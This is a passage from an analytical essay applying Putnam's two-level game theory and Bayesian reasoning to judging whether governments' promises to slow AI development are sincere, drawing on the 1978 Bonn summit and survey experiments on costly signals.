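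Putnam describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables. Foreign governments sit at one, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers sit at the other. A deal has to be accepted at both. A leader's win-set is the set of deals that people at home would accept, and a promise outside it will fail however sincere it is. In the trade talks known as the Kennedy Round, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused. Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato made President Nixon a promise about textiles that Sato couldn't keep. In the mid-1980s, German officials doubted that the Reagan administration could cut the US budget deficit, however good the president's intentions were.

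A president who wants to slow AI development needs others, including companies, to go along. Suppose a match between what a president says at home and abroad raises to 52% the chance that the president wants a slowdown, and presidents who want one get it 60% of the time. The chance that the president wants a slowdown and gets it is then about 31%. An observer who reports 52% when asked for that chance will make the rival look much safer than it is.

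Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a leader chose to break a promise or was unable to keep it. Putnam notes that a negotiator may blame the legislature for a defection that was in fact voluntary. A rival can just as easily mistake an involuntary defection for a voluntary one. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Anyone with that view would see an American company's next large training run as proof that the president had lied about restraint, even if the president had tried to stop it.

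Leaders also leave office. If there is a one in four chance of a new leader within a year, and the observer would start again at 30% with that leader, then a belief of 52% about today's government falls to 46% as a forecast for next year. Patell and Guest suggest that continuous diplomacy can help, because each round of talks provides new evidence.

### When an honest leader sends mixed messages

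Putnam's main example is a leader whose public words were tougher than his intentions. Before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, the United States and others wanted West Germany to stimulate its economy. Officials in Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's office privately thought a stimulus would be good for Germany too, but the finance ministry, the central bank and a coalition partner opposed it. In public, Schmidt acted reluctant to the end. At the summit he let the others push him into a stimulus worth 1% of national income, as part of a package in which President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices. Only Schmidt's closest advisers suspected that he had wanted the deal all along.

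Germany kept the promise Schmidt made in Bonn, though an observer who had compared it with what he said at home would probably have expected him to break it. The Americans used a similar tactic, as their negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press Washington harder on oil imports.

A restrained leader could handle AI the same way. A president who wanted a limit on training runs might tell Americans that the country would never slow down for China, then present the limit as something given in return for Chinese concessions. Tough talk can also get better terms, because a leader who seems constrained at home is harder to pressure. Putnam thinks diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have more difficulty claiming that domestic opposition limits what they can accept, which makes this tactic less available to Xi than to an American president. But Putnam also points out that an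 army can block a deal as effectively as a parliament.

The comparison with AI has limits because Bonn was an economic bargain among allies. Putnam expects foreign pressure to backfire more often when it comes from an adversary, and Schmidt's trick depended on pressure that helped him at home. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) also uses archival research to challenge the two-level theory itself.

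The original example counted everything other than a match as one result, so it didn't separate governments that promise restraint only abroad from those that talk tough everywhere. Suppose 15 of the 30 restrained governments send matching messages of restraint, 9 promise restraint abroad but talk tough at home, and 6 talk tough everywhere. For the 70 racing governments, the numbers are 14, 21 and 35. Of the 30 governments that promise restraint only abroad, 9 are restrained, which is the same 30% the observer started with. Of the 41 that talk tough everywhere, only 6 are restrained, or 15%. With these numbers, the mixed message that most people would call hypocrisy is not evidence either way, and the fall to 21% comes entirely from the governments that talk tough everywhere.

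Tough talk at home can still do damage when foreigners overhear it. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, ran a survey experiment on how foreign leaders' rhetoric affects approval of the president. Aggressive foreign rhetoric reduced the political value of a compromise to the president and raised the approval the president could expect from going to war. So a Chinese leader who talked tough to protect a quiet bargain on AI could make that bargain harder for the American president to accept. Since a leader who wanted the bargain would have some reason to avoid such talk, it is slightly stronger evidence that the leader doesn't want one when the other country is listening. Putnam adds that rallying people behind a hard line can permanently change their views, so they may reject the compromise later.

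Some differences exist because each audience needs different information. A laboratory needs to know which training runs require a permit and who issues it, while a foreign government needs to know what the limit is, how it could notice a violation and whom to call. If an official could fully obey the domestic text and still keep the foreign promise, the two texts are probably parts of one policy.

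### How observers misread the evidence

An observer also has to judge how the rival's politics work, and governments are bad at this. In Bonn, most American officials didn't realize what Schmidt was doing, even though West Germany was a close ally with a free press. Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that decision makers seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and "did pretty miserably" when they tried.

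Officials who know little about a rival's politics are prone to mirror-imaging, the mistake Team B found in American estimates. An American might assume that a Chinese leader who warns the public about AI will suffer politically if the government then races to develop it, as a president might at an election. The Chinese military writers who saw DeepMind as part of the American state may have assumed that American companies answer to their government as Chinese ones do. Both mistakes put the wrong numbers into the ratio, so the result is precise but wrong.

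Another common error is to treat a rival's hard words as sincere and its soft words as tactics. Suppose an observer lowers the belief each time a match fails to appear, as in the original example, but dismisses every match as a trick. After two matches and two failures, all independent, the belief should have risen from 30% to 51%, but this observer's has fallen to 14%. Someone who reads evidence this way can only become more suspicious, even when the rival behaves exactly as a restrained government would.

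The suspicious observer would be right to ignore a match if racing governments faked one as often as restrained governments produced one honestly. But the observer should then ignore the absence of a match too, and the belief should stay at 30% throughout.

Experiments suggest that many people interpret reassuring signals through what they already believe. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the costly signals drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues see this as motivated skepticism, in which people accept information that fits their general outlook and dismiss what doesn't.

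Opinions can also move apart without any bias. If a hawk starts at 10% and a dove at 60%, and both apply the ratio of 2.5 correctly, the hawk rises to 22% and the dove to 79%. The gap between them grows from 50 points to 57. So if hawks moved less than doves, that doesn't by itself show that the hawks reasoned badly. Two people would show bias if they had the same starting belief and the same uncertainty but drew different conclusions from the same evidence, which is how Yarhi-Milo distinguishes biased from rational learning.

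Either way, a government's message to reassure a rival will work best on the officials who already trusted it and will barely move those who most need convincing. An observer who starts with a belief of 10% reaches only 47%, even after seeing the specific order in the table's last row.

Committees may be even harder to reassure than individuals. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which people, alone or in groups, judged an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. Groups initially judged the adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and changed their views less in response to new information. The experiment concerned resolve, not restraint, but a Politburo or a National Security Council that began by assuming its rival was racing might be similarly slow to notice a change.

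### What would make a match more convincing

The best evidence is something a racing government would rarely produce, even if restrained governments don't always produce it. In the table's last row, only 40% of restrained governments send the message, fewer than in the original example. But only 5% of racing governments send it, so the belief that the rival is restrained still reaches 77%, enough to justify the slowdown.

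Consistency is the best evidence of sincerity when a government repeats a specific limit to the officials who must obey it. Suppose a government tells foreigners that no company may train a model above a certain size without a permit, and sends the same number to the agency that issues permits. If it secretly meant to race, it would have to obstruct its own program or tell the agency to ignore the order, and any official who received that secret instruction could leak it. The Bonn promises were similarly specific. Germany and Japan enacted theirs more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, yet almost nobody in Carter's administration argued that the American promise no longer mattered.

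A statement that angers a leader's supporters is also informative if the leader needs them. Putnam points out that the same deal can be easy for one leader to accept and nearly impossible for another. A trade agreement that helps Silicon Valley and hurts steelworkers does little harm to a president who never expected the steelworkers' votes. Likewise, a president who depends on AI investors would risk more by limiting training runs than one who had already lost their support. An observer should therefore look at who complains about a statement and whether the leader quietly withdraws it to calm them.

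Identical wording in both languages helps less, because copying a sentence is easy. Its main value is that neither government can later blame the translator if, for example, the Chinese and English texts both use "must" in requiring companies to stop at a given limit. Identical wording doesn't make a vague commitment clearer, but it can also expose a disagreement early, as the dispute over "super intelligence" did in September 2026.

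Acts that sacrifice money or capability can raise the ratio much further than words. Patell and Guest, considering the narrower promise not to threaten a rival's survival, suggest that a government could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the promise, or require that its AI systems refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty. A rival would also have to check that no secret systems existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would be enough but think several together might be.

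When a government makes a sacrifice, matching messages at home and abroad still help to explain why. A Chinese laboratory might pause a large training run because it is short of chips, or an American one because it is short of money. Restraint is a more likely explanation if the government had already told both foreigners and its own officials that it would order a pause at that point, especially if the laboratory had the chips and money to continue.
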